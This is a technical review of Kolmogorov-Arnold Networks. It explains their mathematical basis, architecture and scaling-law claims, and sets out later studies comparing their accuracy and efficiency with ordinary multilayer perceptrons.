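# Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks: the design and claims of Liu et al. (2024)

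## How a Kolmogorov-Arnold Network is built

A Kolmogorov-Arnold Network (KAN) is a neural network that learns a curve on every connection between its nodes. An ordinary neural network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), learns a single number, called a weight, on each connection and applies the same fixed curve at every node. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed the design in *KAN* as an alternative to the MLP and tested it mostly on small problems from mathematics and physics. The eight authors worked at MIT, Caltech, Northeastern University and a US institute for AI and fundamental physics. They posted the preprint on 30 April 2024 and revised it four times, most recently on 9 February 2025. They gave an oral presentation of a rearranged version at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

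### A theorem with a bad reputation

The name honours Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, who settled a question that David Hilbert had raised in 1900. Hilbert conjectured that some continuous functions of three variables cannot be built out of functions of two. Arnold refuted this in 1957. Later the same year, as Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, recount, Kolmogorov proved something much stronger: functions of one variable are enough, provided one may also add. For any continuous function f of n variables, each between 0 and 1,

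f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σⱼ Φⱼ( Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ) ), with i running from 1 to n and j from 1 to 2n + 1.

To compute f, one passes each input through its own inner curves φⱼᵢ, collects the results in 2n + 1 separate sums, passes each sum through an outer curve Φⱼ, and adds the outputs. A function of two variables uses ten inner curves and five outer ones. The variables are combined only by addition, but this is enough to express multiplication, since xy = ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²) requires only squaring, scaling and adding.

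Liu and colleagues take Kolmogorov's theorem to show that, in a sense, "the only true multivariate function is addition". Ismailov (2024), in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, objects that the theorem covers only continuous functions, which excludes division, for example. The statement is also true for discontinuous functions, but that follows from a proof Ismailov published in 2023. This correction does not affect the networks. A more important difference between the theorem and a KAN is that Kolmogorov's inner curves are the same for every f and only the outer ones change, whereas a KAN learns all of its curves from data. Noorizadegan and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as the inspiration for the design rather than a specification of it.

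The problem is the shape of the curves. Kolmogorov built each inner curve as a staircase, replaced its steps with smaller steps, and repeated this without end. The limit, as Kurkova (1991) describes it in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, is a curve that always rises and has a fractal graph. Robert Hecht-Nielsen had suggested in 1987 that the theorem could help researchers understand multilayer networks. Girosi and Poggio (1989), in *Representation Properties of Networks*, answered that it was irrelevant. By Kurkova's account, they objected that the inner curves are far too jagged, unlike the smooth functions that networks use and that training can adjust little by little. They also objected that the outer curves depend on the particular f, so one cannot write them in advance as a formula with adjustable parameters.

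Kurkova replied by giving up exact equality. A fractal curve is the limit of smooth ones, so an approximation can use smooth curves that an ordinary network can produce, with parameters that vary with f. This answers both objections mathematically, but it does not show that a training procedure would find those curves. Her construction also needed four layers, when other researchers had just shown that three suffice.

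Liu and colleagues accept that the theorem's curves may be unlearnable, but they give two reasons for optimism. First, a network doesn't have to keep to the theorem's two layers and 2n + 1 sums, and a larger one may need only smoother curves. Second, they argue that most functions in science are smooth and built from simple parts, and they compare their approach to that of physicists, who care more about typical cases than worst ones. This assumption is reasonable for textbook formulas, but the theorem doesn't show whether it holds for any given dataset.

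Others had built networks based on the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem before Liu and colleagues. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, cite work from Hecht-Nielsen to the 2003 spline network of Igelnik and Parikh. According to Liu and colleagues, most earlier work kept the original two-layer shape, and much of it did not use modern training methods such as backpropagation, which works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error. They claim the extension to any width and depth as their own contribution.

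There has been some argument over priority. Polar (2024), reviewing a later survey of KANs, complained that its author had ignored research from before 2024, including the first successful implementation, published in 2021, and two versions with splines. Polar had a stake in the matter because he had developed one of these methods with Michael Poluektov. But he found "nothing wrong with the MIT paper" by Liu et al., which cites his work with Poluektov.

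### Curves in place of weights

Suppose a layer receives the numbers x₁, x₂ and so on. In an MLP, node j of the next layer computes

σ( Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ ).

It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and puts the total through a fixed curve σ, the activation function. In a KAN, node j computes

Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ).

In a Kolmogorov-Arnold Network (KAN), every connection has its own activation function, and each node only adds the results. A KAN layer can be written as a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each input, like a layer of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), but its entries are one-variable functions applied to the inputs rather than numbers that multiply them.

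Defining a layer as a self-contained object makes deep KANs possible, because any number of layers can then be stacked. The Kolmogorov-Arnold formula consists of two KAN layers, the inner curves followed by the outer ones. Liu and colleagues describe a network by its shape, the number of nodes in each layer from input to output, so the theorem's network has shape [n, 2n+1, 1]. They summarize the design as MLPs on the outside and splines on the inside, because the wiring represents how the variables combine and the curves represent the one-variable functions. They also acknowledge that a KAN can be rewritten as an MLP, and vice versa.

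A [2,1,1] KAN can exactly represent exp(sin(πx) + y²), a function Liu et al. often use as a test. Of its three connections, the one from x carries the curve sin(πx), the one from y carries y², and the one from the hidden node to the output carries the exponential. If x = 0.5 and y = 1, the first curve gives sin(π/2) = 1 and the second gives 1² = 1. The hidden node adds them to get 2, and the last curve turns this into e² ≈ 7.39, the function's value at that point. An MLP would have to approximate the sine, the square and the exponential with combinations of its one fixed activation curve.

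### What a connection contains

Of course, nobody hands the network a sine. Each connection begins as a flexible curve, and training bends it into shape. The curve has two parts:

φ(x) = w_b · SiLU(x) + w_s · spline(x).

The SiLU is a fixed function, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), that stays near zero for very negative inputs and close to x for large positive ones. The spline gives the function its detailed shape. It is a B-spline, a smooth curve of polynomial pieces, computed as a weighted sum of small bumps. The grid divides the curve's range into G intervals, and the pieces have degree k, usually 3. Each bump is non-zero on at most k + 1 neighbouring intervals, so changing its weight alters the curve only nearby. The factors w_b and w_s are redundant in principle, but Liu et al. keep them to control the size of the curve.

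In the conference version, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain that the SiLU is a gentler term added to the spline to avoid numerical problems. A spline behaves locally like a polynomial, and polynomials inside polynomials quickly reach a high degree, which causes these problems. Two layers of cubics give degree nine, and three give degree 27. They trained [2,1,1] KANs on the test function with and without a gentler term. After ten optimisation steps, the networks with a SiLU or a straight line had already learned the correct curves, while the network with neither had not.

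At the start of training, Liu et al. set w_s to 1 and draw the spline coefficients at random from a narrow range around zero, so the spline is almost flat. They choose w_b by Xavier initialisation, a standard method for setting the random starting weights of an MLP. An untrained KAN is therefore close to an ordinary network with random weights and SiLU as its activation function.

A spline covers only a bounded interval, but the inputs to a hidden connection shift as the earlier layers learn. In the worked example, with x and y between −1 and 1, the hidden sum runs from −1 to 2, but the grid initially covers only −1 to 1. Liu et al. therefore move the grid during training so that it spans the inputs. With G = 5, the initial grid points are −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. If a connection starts to receive inputs between −3 and 3, the points become −3, −1.8, −0.6, 0.6, 1.8 and 3, and the program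 refits the curve to the new grid. Liu et al. also tried rescaling the inputs to a fixed range, but this worked less well.

This flexibility requires more parameters than an MLP of the same shape. A spline with G intervals and degree k has G + k coefficients, so at G = 5 and k = 3 each connection has eight. The [2,1,1] KAN has three connections and therefore 24 spline coefficients. A [2,5,1] KAN, the shape the theorem prescribes for two variables, has 15 connections and 120 coefficients. The two scale factors on each connection add 6 parameters to the first KAN and 30 to the second. A [2,5,1] MLP has only 15 weights and a few constants. In general, a KAN with L layers of N nodes needs on the order of N²LG parameters, compared with N²L for an MLP. Liu and colleagues argue that KANs can usually be much narrower, so the comparison depends on the task. They also acknowledge that KANs are slow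 to train.

### Refining the grid

A spline becomes more flexible as its grid becomes finer. Getting a bigger MLP normally means training a new network from scratch, but one can train a KAN on a coarse grid, then switch to a finer one and continue training. Liu and colleagues call this grid extension. For each connection, the program evaluates the old curve at a sample of inputs and uses least squares to choose the new coefficients, minimising the squared difference between the fine curve and the coarse one. The new curve starts out nearly identical to the old one but has more coefficients to adjust.

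In a test reported in the conference version, a KAN that started with the fine grid, at G = 20, and trained for 200 steps got stuck at a poor solution, while one that trained for 50 steps on each of the grids 3, 5, 10 and 20 in turn did not.

In their main demonstration, Liu et al. train a [2,5,1] KAN on 1,000 samples of the same test function, with 200 steps on each of nine grids from G = 3 to G = 1,000. The training error drops suddenly after each refinement and then levels off. The optimiser fails only at the finest grid. The error on new data falls at first but then rises as the network overfits, meaning that it starts to fit chance features of its training samples.

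Liu and colleagues conjecture that overfitting begins when the network has as many parameters as training samples. They count 15G parameters, where G is the grid size, leaving out the small k term, so with 1,000 samples overfitting should begin at G ≈ 67. They observed it at about 50. The agreement is decent, but the test is weak because the experiment tried no grid sizes between 50 and 100. A [2,1,1] KAN reached a lower error on new data and began to overfit later, as expected, since it has only three connections and the same calculation gives G ≈ 333. However, this smaller network exactly matches the structure of the formula, which is seldom known beforehand with real data. Liu and colleagues therefore propose starting with a larger network and pruning it.

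### Why depth matters

Extra layers are the authors' answer to Girosi and Poggio, so it matters whether they really produce smoother curves. For the conference version the authors tested this on a function of four variables,

exp( ½[ sin(π(x₁² + x₂²)) + sin(π(x₃² + x₄²)) ] ).

The formula has three stages: it squares the inputs and adds them in pairs, then takes the sine of each sum and adds the results, and finally takes the exponential. A three-layer KAN of shape [4,2,1,1] can compute one stage in each layer. The paper compares it with a two-layer KAN of shape [4,9,1], the shape for which Kolmogorov's theorem guarantees a representation. Both networks were trained on 3,000 samples, with grid sizes increasing from 3 to 50.

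The three-layer network learned smooth curves. The two-layer network, which has the theorem's architecture, learned wildly oscillating ones on some connections. It also ended with higher error, even though it had 45 connections and the three-layer network had 11, and it began to overfit on the finer grids. Its oscillating curves clearly illustrate the 1989 complaint.

The test shows that depth can determine whether the curves are learnable, but it covers only one function, which Liu et al. chose because they knew that three layers would suit it. They write that the benefits of depth are hard to prove, and they know of no version of the theorem for deeper networks. A failed training run also does not rule out a smooth two-layer representation, because the optimiser may have missed it. Too much depth can cause problems as well. When they gave exp(sin(πx) + y²) more layers than it needs, the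 extra connections sometimes became harmless straight lines, but with the SiLU term the network could become needlessly complicated. Their approximation theorem assumes that a smooth representation exists and does not provide one.

### What the authors claim

Liu and colleagues make three claims about the finished design. Smaller KANs can match or beat larger MLPs at fitting functions. KANs have "faster neural scaling laws", meaning their error falls more steeply as parameters increase. People can also visualise a trained KAN and interact with it, making it a "collaborator" in scientific research.

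The order of these claims depends on the version. The abstracts in the preprint and on the conference website put accuracy first. In the published proceedings, the authors begin with the difficulty of extracting knowledge from black-box models, recommend KANs "especially when interpretability is desired", and admit that training could be slower than for MLPs. They add in the introduction that interpretability was their original motivation. The scope of the claims also changed. According to the preprint's listing page, "much smaller" KANs rival "much larger" MLPs at fitting data and at solving partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary across space or time. The abstract in the final preprint drops both instances of "much", compares sizes only for function fitting, and limits the general claim that KANs outperform MLPs to "small-scale AI + Science tasks".

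## Do KANs improve faster as they grow?

A bigger network usually makes smaller errors. The error often follows a neural scaling law, meaning it is proportional to N⁻ᵅ, where N is the number of parameters and α is the scaling exponent. Liu and colleagues predict α = 4 for KANs with cubic splines, however many inputs the function has. If they are right, doubling the parameters cuts the error 16-fold.

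Many methods do far worse when there are many inputs. Recording a function's values at ten points along each input takes ten values for one input, a hundred for two, and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality. It also appears in Sharma and Kaplan's prediction that α = 4/d for a model made of cubic pieces, where d is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. At d = 100, α is 0.04, and doubling the parameters reduces the error by less than 3%. Halving the error would take about 34 million times as many parameters, compared with 19% more at α = 4.

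### The theorem

The prediction comes from the paper's main mathematical result, Theorem 2.1. Suppose that some KAN represents f exactly, and that each of its curves is smooth, in the sense of having k + 1 continuous derivatives. Then there is a constant C such that, for every grid size G, a KAN of the same shape with splines of degree k satisfies

|f(x) − KAN(x)| ≤ C · G⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ at every input x.

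The number of inputs doesn't appear in the exponent. If the derivatives of f must also be accurate, as in solving differential equations, the error bound weakens by one power of G for each order of derivative.

The proof is short, and Mukherjee and Talukdar set it out clearly. It starts from a classical fact about splines, that a spline with G intervals can match a smooth curve to within a constant times G⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. The proof then replaces the curves in the exact KAN with splines, one layer at a time, from the last layer to the first. Each replacement changes the output a little, and later layers may magnify the change, but only by a factor that does not grow with G. Adding up the changes, one per layer, gives the bound. For exp(sin(πx) + y²) there are two replacements, first the exponential and then the sine and the square together. Every spline has a single variable, so the exponent does not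 depend on the number of inputs. In a network of fixed shape the number of parameters grows in proportion to G, which is why cubic splines give α = 4.

Liu and colleagues compare this with two other theories that avoid the curse of dimensionality. Michaud and colleagues studied formulas built from operations on one or two numbers and got an exponent of (k + 1)/2, which is 2 for cubic pieces. Poggio and colleagues got m/2 for functions with m continuous derivatives, which is 2 when m = 4. In each theory, the exponent is the function's smoothness divided by the number of variables in the largest building block, which is d for Sharma and Kaplan, two for Michaud and Poggio, and one for KANs. KANs get the best exponent because their theorem makes the strictest assumption about the function.

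### Five formulas

To test the prediction, Liu and colleagues chose five functions that they knew to have smooth representations.

| Function | Inputs | KAN shape | Rival prediction, 4/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| J₀(20x), a Bessel function | 1 | [1,1] | 4 |
| exp(sin(πx) + y²) | 2 | [2,1,1] | 2 |
| xy | 2 | [2,2,1] | 2 |
| exp of the average of sin²(πxᵢ/2) | 100 | [100,1,1] | 0.04 |
| exp(½[sin(π(x₁² + x₂²)) + sin(π(x₃² + x₄²))]) | 4 | [4,4,2,1] | 1 |

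Liu et al. trained each KAN for 1,800 steps with LBFGS, an optimiser that uses its recent steps to estimate how the error surface curves. Every 200 steps they refined the grid, from G = 3 up to G = 1,000. For comparison, they trained MLPs of two to five layers and various widths with the same optimiser for as many steps. The KANs came close to α = 4. The MLPs had trouble reaching even the slower rate of 4/d, and their error soon levelled off. The difference was especially large for the function of 100 variables.

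The [2,1,1] KAN improved more slowly than predicted. When Liu et al. plotted its mean error against its grid size, the error fell roughly as G⁻³, so doubling the grid cut it eightfold instead of 16-fold. A few inputs had much larger errors than the rest, probably near the edges of the range, and the median error fell at a rate closer to G⁻⁴. But the theorem bounds the error at every input, so good splines for those few inputs do exist. The shortfall must come from training, as Liu et al. also suspect.

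The result also depends on the training method. In the conference version, Liu and colleagues report that a similar test on a differential equation needed both the LBFGS optimiser and grid extension to reach the theoretical rate, whereas in practice people use Adam. They add that the result "should not be interpreted as an immediate real-world improvement".

The KANs in the main test also had the right shape from the start. In an appendix to the conference version, Liu et al. fitted exp(sin(πx) + y²) with KANs and MLPs of two, three and four layers. Two-layer KANs, which have the depth the formula needs, easily beat the MLPs on new data. Four-layer KANs trained with Adam did worse than MLPs of the same depth and width at every learning rate tried.

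### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 2.1 assumes smooth curves, which Kolmogorov's theorem does not guarantee. Liu et al. chose the five formulas because they satisfy this assumption. Testing on them is a sensible way to check the mathematics, but it doesn't show how often real problems have this structure.

Even when the assumption holds, the theorem shows only that accurate splines exist, not that an optimiser will find them. According to the conference version, the constant C depends on the network's width and depth, on k, and on the size of the curves and their derivatives. The width has to be at least the number of inputs, so the error may still depend on the dimension through C. The error could then fall at the same rate for two functions but start far higher for one of them.

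Liu and colleagues warn in the conference version that the assumption is strong, so nobody should expect the scaling law to be "universally applicable" across machine learning. They also accept that no method escapes the curse of dimensionality for smooth functions in general.

### Translating a KAN into an MLP

It is still unclear whether the good exponent is due to KANs or to the functions they were tested on. In their May 2026 survey, Mukherjee and Talukdar wrote that nobody had yet rigorously and comprehensively compared the approximation rates of KANs and ordinary networks. An exact translation between the two already existed, which provided part of the groundwork for such a comparison.

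The translation uses the cubic ReLU, an activation function that is zero for negative x and x³ for positive x. A cubic spline switches from one polynomial to another only at its grid points, so one can write it as a weighted sum of cubic ReLUs that switch on at different points. *On the expressiveness and spectral bias of KANs* (Wang, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which shares three of its four authors with the original paper, does this for every connection of a KAN. It shows that a KAN of width W with L layers can be written as an MLP of width (G + 2k + 1)W² with at most 2L layers. Conversely, an MLP with this kind of activation can be written as a KAN of the same width and at most twice the depth, with a grid of only two intervals.

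The two kinds of network can therefore represent the same functions, but converting a KAN to an MLP raises the number of parameters from the order of GW²L to the order of G²W⁴L. At W = 5 and G = 10, that is roughly a 250-fold increase, ignoring constants. Wang and colleagues do not know whether a better-designed deep MLP could use fewer. Their conversion leaves out the SiLU term that normally accompanies each spline, since no sum of polynomial pieces can reproduce it exactly.

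### The curse returns

Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, used this translation to prove that spline KANs suffer from the curse of dimensionality. They consider all functions of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, whose values and derivatives up to order n never exceed 1 in size. A KAN architecture that can approximate every such function to within ε needs at least

c · (ε₀/ε)^(d/4n)

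parameters, where neither c nor the threshold ε₀ depends on d. For n = 1 and an ε of one sixteenth of ε₀, this is c · 2ᵈ, so the minimum doubles with every additional input.

The proof is a counting argument on a grid in d dimensions with M points along each axis, or Mᵈ points in total. Each point may or may not have a small smooth bump, and every pattern of bumps is one of the functions to be approximated. A network that approximates them all must be able to produce every pattern. An MLP with P parameters can do this for at most about P² points, which is a known limit on the flexibility of MLPs. A KAN with P parameters can be translated into an MLP with at most about P² parameters, so a weaker form of the limit applies to KANs.

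The result holds for any depth and any placement of the grid points, but only for KANs without the SiLU term. Adding that term, which is one fixed curve on each connection, is unlikely to remove the curse of dimensionality, though the proof doesn't rule this out. The result is consistent with Theorem 2.1, which covers functions with a smooth representation, because the lower bound concerns the worst case in a much larger class.

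So KANs need structure to escape the curse. MLPs can exploit structure too. Ni and colleagues point to a 2017 result by Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio about functions built up as a tree, in which each node combines two numbers. An MLP wired to match the tree reaches accuracy ε with a number of units proportional to (d − 1)ε^(−2/n), where d is the number of inputs and n is the smoothness of each node's function. This means α = n/2, and the number of inputs affects only the multiplier. The original paper says KANs have an advantage because they use low-dimensional structure "while MLPs do not". This seems to conflict with the m/2 that the same paper credits to Poggio and colleagues.

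### The same curves in an ordinary network

Ni and colleagues then returned to the five formulas, leaving out xy, which cubic splines represent exactly. For the other four, they fitted splines to the known curves without training, at grid sizes from 8 to 128, and translated the resulting KANs into cubic-ReLU MLPs. Each MLP computed the same function as its KAN and so had the same error. For the Bessel function and exp(sin(πx) + y²), a little further training reduced the error.

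The MLPs could thus represent these functions accurately, but they used more parameters, which matters for a claim about scaling. In the networks with more than one layer, the total number of parameters, N, grows as the square of the grid size, G, so an error that falls as G⁻⁴ falls only as N⁻². An exponent of 2 still avoids the curse of dimensionality, but it is half the KAN's. This comparison depends heavily on how one counts parameters, however. Ni and colleagues cite a translation by Qiu and colleagues, into a variant of the MLP, that preserves the number of non-zero parameters. The exercise does show that the plateau in the original experiment was not a limit on what MLPs in general can represent. The training or the choice of activation function must have been at least partly responsible.

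### When inputs interact

Ni and colleagues varied the structure of the target function in a larger set of experiments, with about 175,000 training runs. Each target was a sum of terms, and each term applied a single curve (a square, a sine, a tanh or a SiLU) to a weighted sum of s inputs. At s = 1, each term depends on one input, so the target is a sum of one-variable curves, which is what a single KAN layer computes. At larger s, the inputs interact. The researchers compared spline KANs with the best of four kinds of MLP, at sizes from 250 to 100,000 parameters.

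At s = 1, the KANs had a strong advantage for all four curves. The advantage shrank sharply once the terms mixed several inputs, and the MLPs often did better at the smallest budgets. But for squares of 16 inputs, KANs did better at the largest budget for every value of s. For targets made of sines, the results depended heavily on whether the MLP could use a sine as its activation. Without the sine activation, KANs had the lower error in 20 of 24 settings at 10,000 parameters.

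One test separated what a network can represent from what it learns in training. A sine MLP with 64 hidden nodes can exactly reproduce a target made of 64 sine terms, and with the right weights set by hand, its mean squared error was about 2 × 10⁻¹³. When trained from a random start on the s = 1 version, the same network ended at 0.54, on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1. When given only the directions of the terms, it reached about 9 × 10⁻⁶. The difficulty was in learning which inputs mattered to which term. A KAN starts with a separate curve for every input, so it has much less to learn at s = 1.

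To test the networks on data with no structure, Ni and colleagues gave a random label to each image in MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. With up to 500,000 parameters, the best MLP learned all the labels, while the best KAN got 19.4% right, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. With the true labels, the MLP reached 98.6% on new images and the KAN 97.3%. These KANs had only three grid intervals and lacked the SiLU term, which Liu and colleagues had added to make training easier, so the comparison may be unfair to KANs as people use them.

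Theorem 2.1 still holds, and so does the finding that trained KANs can come close to α = 4 on formulas whose structure suits them, where the MLPs in the same test did not. The practical advantage on such functions is real, and probably owes a lot to training. But the broader idea that KANs are special in escaping the curse of dimensionality is wrong, because they escape it when the target has the right structure, and a suitably built MLP can do the same.

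### More data instead of more parameters

These exponents all describe what happens as the network grows. Adding training data while holding the network fixed follows a different scaling law, with its own exponent. *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators* (Wei Liu, Chatzi and Lai, 2025) derives a rate for this case that is again independent of the number of inputs, if the target has a smooth KAN representation. In the paper's simulations with twice-differentiable curves, the error fell at least as fast as the predicted n⁻⁰·⁸, where n is the number of samples, although the margins of error were too wide to exclude a slightly slower rate.

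Results on images are less regular. In *Neural scaling laws and evolution of learnable activation functions of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks*, Čadež, Lee and Kim (2026) tested three later KAN variants, none of them the original spline design. On MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures, the error first stayed near that of random guessing, then fell quickly, then more slowly. For one small network, the exponent dropped from 0.50 to 0.11 at about 9,300 images. After that, doubling the data reduced the error by only about 7%. The error of their MLP followed a single power law, with no such slowdown.

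KANs did better on a physics problem, estimating three properties of a twisted magnetic material from simulated images. Once there were enough images, the squared error followed a single power law, with exponents between 1.28 and 2.59, compared with 0.82 to 2.29 for MLPs. The MLP figures come from an earlier paper by two of the authors. For the KANs, they cropped the images from 100 by 100 pixels to 28 by 28, so the exponents may not be strictly comparable. Making the KANs bigger helped less than adding data. For the variant that Čadež and colleagues describe in most detail, there was little further gain beyond 16 hidden nodes, although they tested up to 256.

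## Are KANs more accurate than ordinary networks?

Whether KANs are more accurate than MLPs depends on the task and on whether the networks are matched on number of parameters, amount of arithmetic or training time. A network whose error falls quickly as it grows may still be less accurate than another at a practical size or amount of computation. Liu and colleagues mostly compared networks by number of parameters, which favours KANs because they do more arithmetic per parameter than MLPs.

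### Special functions and physics formulas

In the five-formula experiment, each KAN had the right shape from the start. Liu and colleagues ran a harder test on 15 special functions, which are common enough in mathematics and physics to have their own names, such as the Bessel functions and spherical harmonics. Each had two inputs, and nobody knew whether it had a compact KAN representation. The KANs had two to six layers with five nodes in each hidden layer, and their grids grew from 3 intervals to 200. The researchers also pruned some KANs by removing nodes that contributed little. The MLPs had the same depths and either 5 or 100 nodes per layer.

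KANs had a better trade-off between size and error than MLPs on all 15 functions. The most accurate KAN's root mean square error (RMSE), a measure of the typical error, was about 330 times lower than the most accurate MLP's for one Legendre function, but only 13% lower for one Bessel function. The median difference was a factor of about 5.5. This is good evidence that KANs do better on functions of two variables, where splines work best. But the MLPs had only two widths, so trying more might have narrowed the gap.

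The advantage mostly disappeared on simpler formulas. Liu and colleagues tested 27 equations with at least two variables from the Feynman dataset, which is drawn from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks. They compared MLPs with three kinds of KAN: pruned, unpruned, and built by hand to match the formula. They judged KANs and MLPs comparable on average. An MLP had the lowest error on nine formulas and a KAN on the other 18, though each comparison included all three kinds of KAN. They suspect that the formulas were too easy, since most vary smoothly or only rise or fall, while special functions often oscillate. The size of the MLPs is also uncertain, because the final preprint gives their width as 5 nodes and the conference version gives it as 20, with identical errors in both.

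Pruning found some surprisingly small networks. For the relativistic formula for adding velocities, (u + v)/(1 + uv), the KAN the researchers built by hand had five layers, but the pruned KAN had only two. Two are enough because the formula equals tanh(arctanh u + arctanh v), an identity physicists already knew.

### A differential equation

The paper's most striking result comes from solving Poisson's equation, which relates the curvature of an unknown function to a known function. The networks were physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which are trained by penalising output that violates the equation or the boundary conditions, without examples of the solution.

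A KAN with ten hidden nodes and about 100 parameters reached a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻⁵ for an MLP with three hidden layers of 100 nodes and about 10,000 parameters. Liu and colleagues describe the KAN as 100 times more accurate, but this compares squared errors, and its typical error was ten times smaller. They warn that the test may be unfair to MLPs because the true solution, sin(πx) sin(πy²), is a simple formula. Their KANs typically took ten times longer to train than MLPs.

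### Images, harder equations and digits

The conference version includes tests that are closer to ordinary machine learning. In one, a network receives the coordinates of a pixel and must output its brightness. Liu and colleagues used a standard test photograph, a picture of turbulent flow, and Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The strongest baseline was SIREN, an MLP with sine activations. On all three pictures, a KAN with a fine grid in its first layer had a squared error about 30 to 1,200 times lower than that of a SIREN of similar size. With a coarser grid, the KAN did worse than SIREN on *The Starry Night*.

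The KANs took 1,700 to 1,800 seconds to train, compared with about 400 for the SIREN and 110 to 180 for a plain MLP of similar size. The experiment had no separate test data, so it measured how well a network can store a picture rather than how well it generalises.

Liu et al. also added three harder equations that reviewers had suggested. This time they trained every network with Adam and kept the KAN grids fixed, so that the training method would not give KANs an advantage. The table gives the best result for each kind of network. Fourier features are extra sine and cosine inputs that help an MLP represent rapid oscillations.

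| Network | Poisson, rapidly oscillating (relative error) | Allen-Cahn (squared error) | Darcy flow (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAN | 0.090 in 74 s | 0.0034 in 2,801 s | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ in 107 s |
| MLP | 0.553 in 19 s | 0.15 in 478 s | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ in 30 s |
| MLP, ten times as many steps | 0.022 in 202 s | 0.00039 in 4,766 s | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ in 277 s |
| MLP with Fourier features | 0.084 in 232 s | 0.80 in 599 s | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ in 31 s |

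On the Allen-Cahn equation, which describes how a material separates into two phases, the KAN's squared error was 44 times lower than the MLP's after the same number of training steps, but the KAN took six times as long to train. With ten times as many steps, the MLP's error fell to about a ninth of the KAN's, in 1.7 times the KAN's training time. Liu and colleagues did not give the KAN the extra steps, which would have taken about ten hours. On Darcy flow, which describes fluid seeping through a porous material, the best KAN was nearly as accurate as the longer-trained MLP, and the MLP with Fourier features came close in less than a third of the KAN's time.

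KANs were also fragile in these tests. On Darcy flow, increasing the best KAN's grid from 10 to 20 intervals raised its error more than 4,000-fold, and deeper KANs failed outright on both grids. Grid extension might have helped, but the authors deliberately left it out.

On the MNIST digits, KANs gained little accuracy despite taking much longer to train. A KAN with 100 hidden nodes classified 98.2% of the test images correctly after 436 seconds of training, while an MLP of the same shape reached 97.9% after 8 seconds. The difference is 30 images out of 10,000. The KAN also had about ten times as many parameters. Liu and colleagues call the two comparable, but Ni and colleagues found MLPs slightly more accurate.

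Noise may also be a problem. In tests on exp(sin(πx) + y²), Liu and colleagues found that KANs fit their training data much more closely than MLPs did. They therefore expect KANs to gain more from additional data, but also to lose more accuracy when the data are noisy. Most of their accuracy tests used exact values of a function, but real measurements are seldom exact.

### Equal parameters or equal arithmetic

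Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) made the main early challenge in *KAN or MLP*, objecting that existing comparisons were unfair because the networks differed in parameters or in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations a network performs on one input. By their formulas, a KAN connection with five grid intervals and cubic splines has 11 parameters and requires 262 operations, while an MLP connection has one parameter and requires two operations. A KAN can therefore have about 1/11 as many connections as an MLP with the same number of parameters, but only about 1/130 as many as an MLP with the same FLOPs.

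Yu and colleagues compared KANs with ordinary networks on 28 tasks. Eight were formula-fitting tasks from the original paper's section on special functions. With equal parameter counts, KANs did better on seven of the eight. With equal FLOPs, they did better on two, worse on one, and roughly the same on the other five. This independent test therefore largely supports the original result when the networks are matched by parameter count.

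MLPs won most of the other tasks. They did better on all eight image datasets, both audio datasets and six of the eight general machine-learning datasets. KANs won one of the remaining two, and the other was nearly a tie. MLPs also won one of the two text tasks, while the result on the other depended on whether the researchers matched the networks by parameters or FLOPs.

The experiment also had weaknesses. Outside the formula tasks, the KANs in the main comparison had at most 16 nodes in each hidden layer, which is very narrow for images with hundreds of pixels. On several kinds of data, the MLPs had normalisation layers, which help stabilise training, but the KANs did not. Yu and colleagues tried wider spline ranges to compensate. When they repeated four of the comparisons with LBFGS, the optimiser Liu and colleagues had preferred, and allowed KANs up to 32 nodes per layer, the winners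 were largely the same.

### Is a KAN an MLP with learnable splines?

Yu and colleagues argue that a KAN is a special kind of MLP. Its layers differ from ordinary ones only in that their curves are learnable and are applied before the weighted sum instead of after it. In a deep network, where the two operations alternate, the order makes little difference.

The algebra of splines supports this view. All the connections that leave a node can share one grid, and so the same set of bumps. A program can compute the bumps once for each input and build every output as a weighted sum of them. With G = 5 and k = 3, each input becomes eight bump values and one SiLU value, and an ordinary weight matrix combines these values into the outputs.

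Yu and colleagues gave MLPs learnable B-splines as activation functions to test whether the splines explained the KANs' advantage. These MLPs matched or beat KANs on every formula task. The splines also raised MLPs to about the KANs' level on the two general datasets where KANs had been competitive, but helped very little on images. Whether the spline came before or after the weights made no significant difference, nor did giving every connection its own spline.

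This result is good evidence that the accuracy on formulas comes from learnable splines rather than from their placement on the connections. Liu and colleagues had listed these as two separate changes from an MLP and asked which mattered more. Because an MLP with learnable splines isn't an ordinary MLP either, the result weakens the claim that KANs are a fundamentally different kind of network more than the claim that they improve on the standard one.

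In the conference version, Liu and colleagues call the objection reasonable, but reply that the two kinds of network may still train and generalise differently, and that this needs more study. For example, they cite Wang and colleagues' finding that KANs have less spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn slow variations before rapid ones. Ni and colleagues' sine experiment also supports the reply, because an MLP failed to learn a target it could represent.

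### Learning without forgetting

A neural network trained on a second task often gets worse at the first, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Splines may help because each coefficient affects only a small part of a curve. Liu and colleagues tested this on a function of one variable with five peaks, training the networks on one peak at a time. The KAN still fit the earlier peaks after learning new ones, but the MLP did not.

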